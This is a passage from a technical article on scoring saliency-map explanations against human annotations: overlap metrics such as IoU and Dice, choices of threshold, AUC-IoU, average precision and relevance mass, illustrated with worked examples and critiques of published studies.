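| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset: the tyre of a tractor | Insufficient subset: the faces of two whippets sitting in a shopping cart, the labelled object |
| High recall, low precision | Context dependent: a streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a trailer truck and the field beside it, which the model calls a harvester |
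| Low IoU | Sufficient context: the helmet of a snowmobile driver | Distractor: a church behind a moped |

The tractor and the streetcar could have the same IoU but need different responses. A classifier that recognises tractors by a tyre may fail when the tyre is hidden, and one that depends on tracks may fail when a streetcar is in a depot. The categories overlap, since a map with perfect precision and a recall of 0.25 also has a low IoU. Boggust and colleagues leave the boundary between "high" and "low" to the analyst, who should choose it based on the distribution of scores.

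A dermatologist spent 30 minutes using the system to examine a classifier of skin lesions. The saliency maps came from LIME, and traced outlines of the lesions served as human ground truth. The dermatologist was not troubled by images with high recall and low precision, in which the model also relied on surrounding skin. Cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so the model might have detected a real sign of disease there. Images with low IoU were more damaging. In many of them, the classifier relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts that occurred only in the benign images, and the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model."

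The other expert had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), an explainer that looks for a small set of words sufficient for the model to give the same answer. Most of its explanations of beer reviews had high precision, as the researcher had hoped. High recall would have been the wrong goal, because the marked sentences contain many words that a minimal explanation should omit. By sorting the reviews by score, the researcher also found that a model could predict a good rating for a beer's appearance from the word "beautiful" alone. Some reviews where the explanation and the marks did not overlap had incomplete or incorrect annotations, which had gone unnoticed in an earlier reading of the unsorted file.

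Overlap can also serve as a search tool. A user paints over part of a photograph, and Shared Interest compares this region with the model's saliency maps for all 1,000 of its classes. Painting over a hat in a picture of a dog returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet".

Two conversations, neither with a comparison group, are weak evidence that the scores improve judgement. But the experts drew different conclusions from high precision than from high recall, which is the main argument for reporting both. In all of these examples, the explainer stays the same while the inputs or classes vary. Boggust and colleagues built the system to study models, and ranking explainers requires more of the scores.

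An outline of the object can also leave out context that people use to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues point out that a person may need to see the ice rink to recognise a round black object as a hockey puck. A saliency map that matched that person's reasoning would have low precision when scored against an outline of the puck.

### IoU and Dice on many images

Dice and IoU rank the maps for a single image in the same order. *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024) gives the largest possible gap between their values as 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, which occurs when IoU is 0.41 and Dice is 0.59.

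Mean IoU and mean Dice over several images can rank explainers differently because Dice is a nonlinear function of IoU. A small gain in IoU raises Dice by about twice as much when IoU is near 0, but by only about half as much when IoU is near 1. Mean Dice therefore favours explainers that avoid very poor results, while mean IoU gives relatively more weight to turning good results into excellent ones. This is why, in the earlier two-image example, the explainer with one perfect map and one complete miss had the higher mean IoU, while the steady one had the higher mean Dice.

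Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, note that pooling restores the agreement between Dice and IoU. Pooling sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing. The formula linking the two metrics then holds for the totals, so both give the same ranking. However, large objects dominate the result. In a test with artificial masks, Pang and Zhao compared a generally good prediction with one that left out small parts of the target. Averaged over the images that contained a target, their IoUs were 0.88 and 0.69. Pooled, they were 0.97 and 0.94, so the missing parts barely affected the score.

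### Where to draw the line

Pang and Zhao show how much can depend on the step from a graded map to a mask. They drew 300 artificial masks and made four kinds of prediction for each, with values between 0 and 1. These were predictions of a target's location and not saliency maps, but the arithmetic is the same. Each of three cut-offs produced a different winner by mean IoU:

| Cut-off | Generally good | Low confidence, sharp edges | Too wide | Small parts missing |
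|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The low-confidence prediction had the right shape but modest values, so it did best at a cut-off of 0.25 and had nothing left above 0.75. The prediction that was too wide did better with a high cut-off, which trimmed its edges.

#### Cut-offs based on the scores

Many evaluators rescale each map and then cut it at a fixed threshold. Rescaling is necessary because the highest score varies greatly between images. Some divide by the highest score, and others also shift the lowest score to zero. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) lists how earlier papers that located objects with heat maps handled the threshold. Several used 0.2, one searched a grid of values, and another did not discuss it. In an experiment on skin lesions,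 Aksoy treats 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as representative.

A fixed cutoff is reasonable if scores fall away from the peak similarly in every map. It suits smooth maps but works badly for maps with a few extreme scores. If one pixel scores 10 and the rest of the object scores 4, a cut at half the maximum keeps only that pixel. Extremely low scores cause too much of the map to be highlighted, a problem that *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) traces to dark "sinkholes" in the map. If a map scores 6 to 10 on the object, 0 on the background and −15 in one corner, shifting the minimum to zero and dividing by the range of 25 raises the background to 0.6, so a cut at 0.5 highlights nearly everything.

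Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how the cutoff applied to saliency maps affects the ranking of ten explainers related to Grad-CAM. On brain scans, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 of the maximum moved their own multi-scale method from first place to eighth and LayerCAM, an older method, from eighth to first.

Another rule keeps the features that score at least one or two standard deviations above the map's mean. Boggust and colleagues used one standard deviation for gradient maps so that the number of highlighted pixels could vary from image to image. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent of the pixels pass at one standard deviation and 2 percent at two. The rule suits maps in which a small region scores well above the rest, but it limits how much of the image can be marked. By Cantelli's inequality, no more than half of the pixels can lie one standard deviation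 above the mean, and no more than a fifth can lie two above it. If a quarter of the pixels score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The cut-off at two standard deviations is then 1.12, so the mask is empty.

Otsu's method chooses a separate cut-off for each map. It tries every split of the pixels into a high and a low group and keeps the one that maximises w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)², where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the pixels and m₁ and m₂ are their mean scores. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) applies it to all the explainers in its comparison and describes it as simulating a cut-off tuned by a person. The method works well when the scores form two clear clusters, and less well when they decline gradually or include an outlier. Suppose six pixels score 0, three score 4 and one scores 10. Otsu's method highlights the top four, because that split gives 7.3 and keeping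 only the top pixel gives 6.8. If the top pixel scored 20 instead, the two splits would give 15.4 and 31.4, and the mask would shrink to that one pixel.

#### Cut-offs based on size

Keeping the top *k* percent of features avoids trouble with outliers because only the order of the scores matters. Bertolini and colleagues did this by replacing each pixel's score with the share of pixels in the tile that scored lower. The rule suits a collection in which the important region always fills about the same share of the input. It highlights the same number of pixels in smooth and scattered maps, even when a map is nearly flat.

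Bertolini and colleagues consider IoU unsuitable for comparing such masks with annotations, because the evaluator has fixed the size of one mask while the other varies. The best attainable IoU shows the extent of the problem:

| Rule | Object fills 5% | Object fills 20% | Object fills 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Top 25 percent | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
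| Same size as the human mask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Boggust and colleagues accept size-based cut-offs when the human masks are similar in size, as they may be in standardised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a rule based on the scores or on the model's behaviour.

Matching each saliency mask to the size of its human mask removes the ceiling. When |S| = |H|, precision, recall and Dice all equal |S ∩ H| / |H|, and IoU follows from Dice. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this rule to test explanations of disturbances in electrical signals, because IoU then measures where the explainer highlights, not how much. It also warns that high scores become trivial when the disturbance lasts for nearly the whole recording. If it fills 95 of 100 time steps, any two masks of that size share at least 90, so even the worst map has an IoU of 0.90.

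Matching the size of the highlighted region to the size of the annotated one helps explainers that order the features well but don't usefully indicate where the important region ends. But it removes the difference between highlighting too much and too little, which was one of the main reasons for using regions. Nobody can apply it to a new scan either, because the lesion's size is unknown until someone outlines it.

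Lago and colleagues draw a square around the point of highest activation in a mammogram and compare it with a square around the lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what changes, did much better on this test than Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern in the network's activations. The square suits a single compact lesion, but it uses only the map's peak, so a small spot and a diffuse region that peak at the same point receive the same score.

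#### Cut-offs based on other images or on the model

An evaluator can instead choose the cut-off that works best on a separate set of annotated images and then apply it to the test images. Giving each explainer its own cut-off avoids penalising explainers whose scores are generally low. The approach requires extra annotations and test images that resemble the tuning images, and it favours explainers whose scores mean much the same from one image to the next. *AutoThreshold* (2026), which studies masks for image segmentation, compares a tuned cut-off with a fixed value of 0.5 and with Otsu's method. It uses the best cut-off chosen from the test annotations only as an ideal reference, because deployed systems do not have access to those annotations.

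The best cut-off also depends on the metric used for tuning. *Affordance2Action* (2026) presents a system that predicts heat maps of where a robot should act on objects. A cut-off of 0.1 gave the highest IoU averaged over images, 0.2 gave the highest pooled IoU, and 0.3 was best for a measure that rewards close fits. The differences were small in this case. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the average IoU from 28.5 to 28.2 percent.

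Finally, the model's confidence can determine the size of the mask. For the beer reviews, Boggust and colleagues added words in order of their Integrated Gradients scores until the model returned its original prediction with 85 percent confidence. The comparison then partly tests faithfulness, because the mask must contain enough words for the model to reach that confidence. Like deletion tests, this method has the weakness of running the model on incomplete texts.

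This rule produces small masks for explainers that rank the decisive words first, which can lower their IoU. Suppose annotators mark a sentence of 20 words. One explainer needs only four words, all from the sentence, so its precision is 1 and its IoU is 0.20. Another needs 30 words, 15 of them from the sentence, so its precision is 0.50 but its IoU is 0.43. Precision is the fairer score if the goal is a short explanation.

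### Strict cut-offs and smooth maps

In an appendix, Boggust and colleagues applied many of these rules to seven explainers, using photographs of vehicles. Stricter cut-offs raised precision and lowered recall and IoU. Higher precision and lower recall are expected if the highest scores lie inside the marked region. IoU would not always fall, because the change depends on how large the highlighted area is compared with the object.

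Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that raising the cut-off can either lower or raise the overlap score. In everyday photographs where the boxes covered 44 percent of the picture on average, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 of the maximum lowered LayerCAM's mean IoU from 51.9 to 20.8 percent. On brain scans, where tumours fill only a few percent of the image, the same change raised mean IoU from 8.0 to 15.9 percent. A strict cut-off excludes parts of a large object from the marked region, but around a small tumour it mostly excludes healthy tissue.

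Boggust and colleagues also found that explainers with continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often scored higher than those with scattered points. Part of this advantage comes from counting pixels individually. If a map highlights every second pixel of a 20-pixel object and nothing else, its IoU is 0.50. A smooth blob that covers the object and ten pixels around it scores 0.67. A viewer might see the dots as a shape and find them more accurate than the blob, so the argument that people see regions doesn't always support measuring overlap pixel by pixel.

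Large objects further increase the advantage of broad maps. In the everyday photographs, the multi-scale method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ranked eighth of ten by IoU at half the maximum, even though its highest point fell inside the box on 94.7 percent of images, more often than any other method's. It ranked first by IoU on the images whose object filled less than a tenth of the frame.

Because of these effects, Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only within a single explainer and a single rule for making masks. This hardly limits them when they sort images or reviews for one model, but it is a serious obstacle to using overlap to choose between explainers, which always requires comparing scores across methods. Using the same cut-off for every explainer keeps the masking rule fixed but still compares scores from different explainers.

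The *Saliency-Bench* results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the caution is justified. Integrated Gradients, which produces scattered maps, had a higher mean IoU than Grad-CAM on all eight datasets with both convolutional networks they tested, the opposite of what Boggust and colleagues' finding would suggest. The cut-off may partly explain the higher scores, since a low one can spread a scattered mask over much of the picture. But Grad-CAM did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons when Zhang and colleagues checked only whether the map's highest point lay inside the human mask, which requires no cut-off.

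## The case for scoring a heat map at every threshold

Evaluators who see no good reason to prefer one cut-off to another can score each heat map at many cut-offs and combine the scores into a single number. Aksoy argues for this approach using photographs of skin lesions, where the choice of cut-off changes which explainer scores highest.

### Seven explainers on 500 skin images

Aksoy retrained the last stage of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to tell melanomas from other skin lesions. Aksoy compared seven explainers on 500 test images, including 167 melanomas, each with a mask of the lesion. Four are versions of Integrated Gradients: the plain method, SmoothGrad (which averages over noisy copies of the image), Guided (which follows a different path) and Blur (whose path starts from a blurred image). XRAI groups Integrated Gradients scores into regions and favours those with the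 densest scores. The other two are LIME and Grad-CAM.

Aksoy rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and computed its IoU with the lesion mask at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. AUC-IoU is the area under the curve of IoU plotted against the cut-off. It is different from the AUC in the earlier sections, which is the area under the ROC curve.

| Explainer | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
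|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Plain Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score stays the same, but the other explainers' scores drop below it as the cut-off rises. XRAI leads at 0.3 and 0.5, scores just below LIME at 0.7, and has the largest area. Plain Integrated Gradients is last at every cut-off. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM also swap ranks, and their areas do not differ significantly.

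LIME's constant score is odd because LIME normally gives each patch its own weight, so raising the cut-off should remove the weaker patches. An IoU that is identical to four decimal places at three cut-offs suggests that these maps had only two levels. XRAI also works with regions but loses nearly half its IoU between 0.3 and 0.7, which is evidence against Aksoy's explanation that LIME's score is stable because it uses patches. If the LIME maps did have only two levels, they already contained a cut-off, and varying the threshold afterwards could not remove its influence.

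Grad-CAM's place in the table also depends on Aksoy's choice of layer. Aksoy took the maps from the third of the network's four stages, which had not been retrained on skin lesions, while Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer.

### Percentage points and a missing tenth

Aksoy writes that the choice of threshold alone can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points". Rankings have no percentage points, and the figure describes relative scores. For each explainer and cut-off, Aksoy computes

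(AUC-IoU − IoU at the cut-off) / IoU at the cut-off

For plain Integrated Gradients, this figure is −32.9 percent at a cut-off of 0.3 and +202.7 percent at 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. The IoU fell by only 0.07, from 0.090 to 0.020, and the explainer stayed in seventh place. The swing is large because the formula divides by a number close to zero. The change of leader at 0.7 is better evidence that thresholds matter, but the two explainers are only 0.008 apart there.

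LIME's area is 10 percent below its IoU at all three cut-offs. Aksoy marks these differences as statistically significant, but they arise only because the area is computed over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, a width of 0.9. A map with a constant IoU of 0.1565 therefore has an area of 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.1409, and even a perfect map would score only 0.9. Dividing the areas by 0.9 gives average IoUs of 0.205 for XRAI and 0.157 for LIME, without changing the order.

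The overall order also hides large differences by lesion size. Blur comes second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, although its area is 0.096 on both. LIME moves from fifth on small lesions to second on large ones, and Grad-CAM's area rises from 0.046 to 0.171. On small lesions, XRAI's area of 0.106 is only slightly larger than Blur's, though Aksoy concludes that XRAI substantially outperforms all alternatives there. On large lesions, highlighting the whole picture would beat at least three of the seven explainers.

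### Average precision

Average precision also covers every cut-off, but it uses only the order of the scores. The evaluator goes down the explainer's list from the highest-scoring feature to the lowest and calculates precision and recall at each step. If Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall after *k* features, then

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Recall rises only when the next feature is one that people marked, so average precision is the mean of the precision values at the marked features.

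In the earlier example with ten words, suppose people marked only words 1, 2 and 3. Explainer A ranks them fourth, fifth and sixth, so the precision at those ranks is 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.38. Explainer B ranks them first, second and third and scores 1. If people had marked words 1 to 6 instead, A would score 1 and B 0.78. Average precision removes the cut-off on the explainer's side, but the human mask still has a boundary, and moving that boundary can change which explainer scores higher.

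Average precision is one way to compute AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) instead uses the trapezoidal rule, which joins the points of the curve with straight lines. For explainer A and three marked words, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.30 and average precision gives 0.38, so researchers who report AUPRC need to say which calculation they used.

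In *SCENE*, Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) compute average precision for each film review against the words that people marked, then take the mean over all reviews. They consider this metric better suited to continuous scores than accuracy or exact matches, which require a yes-or-no decision about each word.

Average precision also gives more weight to the top of the list than Spearman correlation does. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of threshold-free metrics, explains that AUPRC and the area under the ROC curve agree when one explainer's curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere. When the curves cross, AUPRC favours the one that finds marked features early. Suppose people marked 10 of 100 cells, and two maps rank them as follows:

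| Ranks of the ten marked cells | Average precision | AUC (ROC) | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, then 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The first map's five highest-scoring cells are all correct, but it scores the other half of the marked region too low. The second map's ten highest-scoring cells are all wrong. Average precision gives the first map a higher score, and someone who looks only at the brightest spots would prefer it too.

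### Scores from object localisation

Research on object localisation shows that a fixed threshold can mislead researchers. In weakly supervised localisation, a network learns only from labels such as "duck", and researchers use its heat maps to locate the duck. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue against a fixed threshold because the best value varies greatly with the pictures and the network.

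When the annotations are boxes, they proceed as follows:

1. Rescale each map and cut it at a threshold.
2. Draw the tightest box around the largest connected highlighted area.
3. Count the share of pictures in which this box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box.
4. Repeat for every threshold and report the highest share.

A revised version draws a box around each connected area and uses the best match. It also averages the results across required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so that both loose and tight fits count.

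When the annotations are masks, heat maps can be scored with pixel average precision. This metric pools the pixels from all pictures of a class, computes precision and recall at each threshold, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve. The final score is the average over classes.

These scores cast doubt on the field's reported progress over class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Published accuracy on a set of bird photographs had risen from 49.4 percent with CAM to 62.3 percent with a later method. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of annotated pictures for tuning and used threshold-independent scores, CAM averaged 64.5 across three datasets, and five later methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. Some of the later methods had spread high heat-map values over more of the object, which helps at a fixed threshold but hardly improves the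 boxes at the best one. The threshold explains only part of the difference from the published results, since many earlier papers had also counted whether the network named the object correctly.

Choe and colleagues also tested gradient-based explainers, after blurring the heat maps. On everyday photographs, Integrated Gradients had a pixel average precision of 57.5 and plain gradients 54.8, compared with 60.5 for CAM. A blob in the centre of every picture scored 46.7.

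### The share of relevance inside the mask

Evaluators don't need a cut-off if they sum the scores directly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines relevance mass accuracy as the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole picture. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report a similar measure called the energy-based pointing game.

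Arras and colleagues object that IoU favours maps that cover the whole object, even though a classifier may need only part of it. Relevance mass has the opposite tendency, since a map with all its relevance on one pixel of the object scores a perfect 1.

Arras and colleagues use computer-generated scenes with three to ten coloured shapes on a plain surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask covers the sphere. The computer that draws the scene also produces the mask, so no human annotates it. They compare relevance mass with relevance rank accuracy. For a mask of K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of those pixels that are among the K highest-scoring pixels in the heat map.

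| Explainer | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects | Mass, large objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

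The two scores rank the explanation methods in much the same order, with some exceptions. On large objects, Grad-CAM ties with plain gradients on rank accuracy but scores far lower on mass accuracy. Its highest-scoring pixels often lie on the object, but its smooth heat map also spreads relevance over the surroundings. Mass accuracy also varied more from picture to picture than rank accuracy did, which Arras and colleagues attribute to mass accuracy's sensitivity to a few extreme pixels.

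Each explainer was run with the settings that scored best on the benchmark itself. With its usual black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have scored only 0.27 on both measures. The table therefore shows what each explainer can achieve when tuned against the masks, and a user without masks might get much worse results.

### What happens when every score is squared

Squaring non-negative scores keeps their order. If the scale of a saliency map is arbitrary, squaring should not affect its evaluation.

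Suppose people marked 20 pixels in a picture of 100. The heat map scores the marked pixels 1, one background pixel 0 and the other 79 background pixels 0.5. At cut-offs up to 0.5, the explainer's mask contains 99 pixels and its IoU is 20/99, or about 0.20. Above 0.5, the mask contains only the marked pixels and the IoU is 1. Over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, AUC-IoU is therefore 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 1, or about 0.54. Squaring the scores lowers the 79 background pixels from 0.5 to 0.25, so the IoU reaches 1 at a lower cut-off and AUC-IoU rises to 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1, or about 0.74.

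| Score | Original map | Squared map |
|---|---|---|
| IoU at a cut-off of 0.4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| AUC-IoU | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Relevance mass inside the mask | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Best IoU over all cut-offs | 1 | 1 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

AUC-IoU averages over cut-offs on the map's scale, so changing the scale changes how much each possible mask counts toward the score. Average precision and Spearman correlation use only the order of the map's values, so changes of scale that preserve this order don't affect them.

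Rescaling the maps first does not solve this. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explainers on different kinds of network, takes the absolute values of the scores and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The stated aim is to remove arbitrary differences of scale. Rescaling fixes the two ends, but the scores in between can still bunch near the top or the bottom. Both maps in the table already run from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values can also change the order of the pixels, which affects average precision and Spearman correlation too. For example, a pixel at −0.9, which counts as evidence against the class, ends up above one at 0.5.

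*Attention IoU* (2025), a study of bias in face classifiers, compares maps without a threshold by using their raw values in a generalised IoU. Its score is scale invariant in the narrower sense that multiplying a whole map by a constant does not change it. When one map is a binary mask, the numerator measures the share of the other map's relevance that falls inside the mask, and squaring that map's values changes this share.

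Squaring also occurs in practice. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, and an explainer may score each separately. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three scores into one. Adding the squared scores worked best for relevance mass, while taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy.

A few extreme scores can lower AUC-IoU more than a bright background does. If the earlier object, with one pixel at 10 and the rest at 4, covers 20 pixels on a background of 0, every cut-off above 0.4 of the maximum leaves a single highlighted pixel. AUC-IoU is then only 0.38, although the map separates object from background perfectly. Extreme scores may also have lowered the AUC-IoU of plain Integrated Gradients on the skin images, where its IoU fell steeply as the cut-off rose. XRAI's AUC-IoU was three times as large, but part of the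 difference may come from how the scores were distributed rather than where they were high.

When pixels from several pictures are pooled, one threshold applies to all of them, so rescaling each picture differently can change pixel average precision, although squaring every map after rescaling does not. Suppose people marked 20 of 100 pixels in each of two pictures. In the first map, the marked pixels score 1, one background pixel scores 0 and the rest score 0.6. In the second, one marked pixel scores 1, the other marked pixels score 0.5 and the background scores 0. Each map alone has an average precision of 1, but together they score 0.68, because most of the first picture's background scores higher than most of the second picture's marked pixels.

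The results of Choe and colleagues show the same effect. They usually shifted each map's minimum to 0 and its maximum to 1, and on the bird photographs CAM then led the training method CutMix by 70.8 to 69.8. When they only divided each map by its maximum, CutMix led by 73.4 to 72.3. The differences are small and did not change their broader conclusion that the field had made little progress, but they show that the way maps are scaled can affect even a score that doesn't depend on a threshold.

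If scores were replaced with their ranks within each picture, squaring the scores would not change AUC-IoU. Each cut-off would then fix the size of the mask, which limits the attainable IoU. A perfect map of an object that covers a fraction *p* of the picture would score p/2 + p ln(1/p) when averaged over all mask sizes. That is 0.42 for an object covering a fifth of the picture and 0.17 for one covering a twentieth, so evaluators would have to divide each picture's score by its maximum before averaging over pictures.

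Sensitivity to scale is sometimes useful. A viewer would see the half-lit background of the original map as a haze, and squaring the values would make the object stand out more. Average precision is the same for both maps, and would even be perfect for a map with 1.00 on the object and 0.99 everywhere else. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports relevance mass alongside IoU at a matched mask size for a similar reason. Relevance mass shows how much relevance falls outside the disturbance in a signal, while IoU shows whether the highest scores are in the right place. Relevance mass makes most sense when all the explainers' values mean the same thing, such as shares of the model's output.

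### Choosing the best threshold on the test data

A best-threshold score uses the annotations twice, once to choose the threshold and once to judge the result. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) criticise Choe and colleagues for this, arguing that the reported accuracy is too optimistic because new pictures come without annotated boxes. Murtaza and colleagues instead generate approximate boxes automatically for a separate set of pictures, use them to choose one threshold, and apply it to the test set. This gave accuracy comparable to that of the original procedure, while Otsu's method, which needs no boxes, gave noticeably lower accuracy.

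The objection matters most for claims about how well a system will work. In a comparison of explainers, each one is scored at its best threshold, which shows how good a region its map contains. But this helps an explainer whose best threshold is hard to guess more than one that works well at almost any threshold.

Choosing a threshold for each picture is much more generous than choosing one for the whole dataset. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) does this for brain tumours, trying percentile cut-offs from 70 to 97 on each scan and keeping the one with the highest Dice score against the true mask. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 71 to 96, so the highlighted area varied from about 29 to 4 percent of the scan, depending on the size of the tumour. Each explanation method therefore benefits from rough information about tumour size taken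 from the mask. Even so, the mean Dice score was only 0.38 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.24 for ScoreCAM, which does not use gradients.

Choosing the best cut-off for each picture can also produce a different winner from choosing one cut-off for all pictures. Pang and Zhao explain that taking a maximum before averaging over pictures is different from taking it afterwards. Suppose one explainer has an IoU of 0.8 at a low cut-off and 0.2 at a high one on the first picture, and the reverse on the second. Another has 0.6 at both cut-offs on both pictures. The first explainer wins by 0.8 to 0.6 if the cut-off is chosen separately for each picture, but loses by 0.5 to 0.6 if both pictures share one. The area under the IoU curve avoids this ambiguity, because the area under the average curve equals the average of the areas for each picture.

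### Averaging over cut-offs nobody uses

AUC-IoU gives weight to masks that no one will ever see. It counts a cut-off of 0.1, which may highlight most of a picture, as much as one of 0.5. If a clinic's software showed only the pixels above 0.7 of the maximum, Aksoy's results would slightly favour LIME, and XRAI's lead at lower cut-offs would be irrelevant. Weighting every cut-off equally is also a choice, and evaluators who expect cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.6 could average over that range instead.

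Average precision has a similar weakness, because it averages over every marked feature, however low the explainer ranks it. If people marked 20 words and the reader will see only five, at least 15 of the 20 precision values in the average are for words the reader won't see highlighted. Precision among the top five words would directly measure how well the highlights the reader sees match the human annotations.

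Averaging over thresholds makes more sense when nobody knows how the maps will be used, or when viewers see the full range of colours. Even then, the curve is more informative than the area under it. Choe and colleagues prefer precision and recall to a single IoU partly because users can pick the point on the curve that suits their task. In Aksoy's experiment, the IoU at each threshold shows where LIME overtakes XRAI, which can't be seen from the two areas alone.

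### Average precision and the size of the marked region

A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, the share of features that people marked. A score of 0.3 is worse than chance if people marked half the picture, but six times the chance level if they marked a twentieth of it. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) proves that the lowest possible score also depends only on prevalence. On a large picture, ranking every marked pixel below every unmarked one gives an average precision of 0.31 if people marked half the pixels, but only 0.03 if they marked a twentieth.

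*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives how precision changes when an explainer's error rates stay the same. If *r* is the number of marked features divided by the number of unmarked ones,

precision = r × recall / (r × recall + false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is the share of unmarked features that the explainer highlights. Consider two-level maps that highlight 80 percent of the marked pixels. An accurate map also highlights 10 percent of the background, and a less accurate one 30 percent.

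| Share of pixels marked | Average precision, accurate map | Average precision, less accurate map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The maps have ROC AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75 in every row. On any one picture, prevalence is the same for all explainers, and the more accurate map always scores higher. But when evaluators average over pictures with objects of different sizes, explainers with equal mean AUCs can have different mean average precisions. An explainer that is accurate on the picture with 20 percent marked and less accurate on the one with 50 percent marked has a mean average precision of 0.63, while one with the opposite pattern has 0.59.

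*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence is undesirable for comparing models in general, but acknowledges that precision and recall may be closer to what matters when people use a model. A heat map that highlights a tumour along with nine times as much healthy tissue is a poor guide, and its precision is only 10%, even if the highlighted healthy tissue is a small share of the scan.

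Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for small and large objects. They can also compute precision as if every picture had the same ratio of marked to unmarked features, which *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* describes as normalised precision. Neither helps much when people marked very few features. If they marked a single word, average precision is 1 divided by the word's rank, so dropping from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while dropping from tenth to twentieth lowers it by only 0.05.

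## The case for fitting the map to each metric

Researchers who predict where people look have also had to deal with metrics that disagree. Their programs map the places in a picture that are likely to draw people's eyes. The researchers also call these saliency maps, although they predict human behaviour rather than explain a model's output. They compare the maps with fixations, the points where people's eyes come to rest, which they record with an eye-tracker.

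Some of these researchers derive a different map for each metric from the same forecast, because they no longer expect one map to score well on every metric.

### Eight metrics for gaze maps

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) studied eight metrics on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. In one experiment, they took the human map itself, made by blurring the fixations, and set a random quarter of its above-average pixels to zero. They measured how far each metric's score fell, on a scale where 100 percent is a fall to the score of a uniform map.

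| Metric | What it measures | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | Work needed to reshape one map into the other | 2% |
| Pearson correlation | Linear agreement between the two maps | 15% |
| AUC | Chance that a fixated spot outscores another spot | 17% |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) | Mean score at fixated spots, in standard deviations above the map's mean | 19% |
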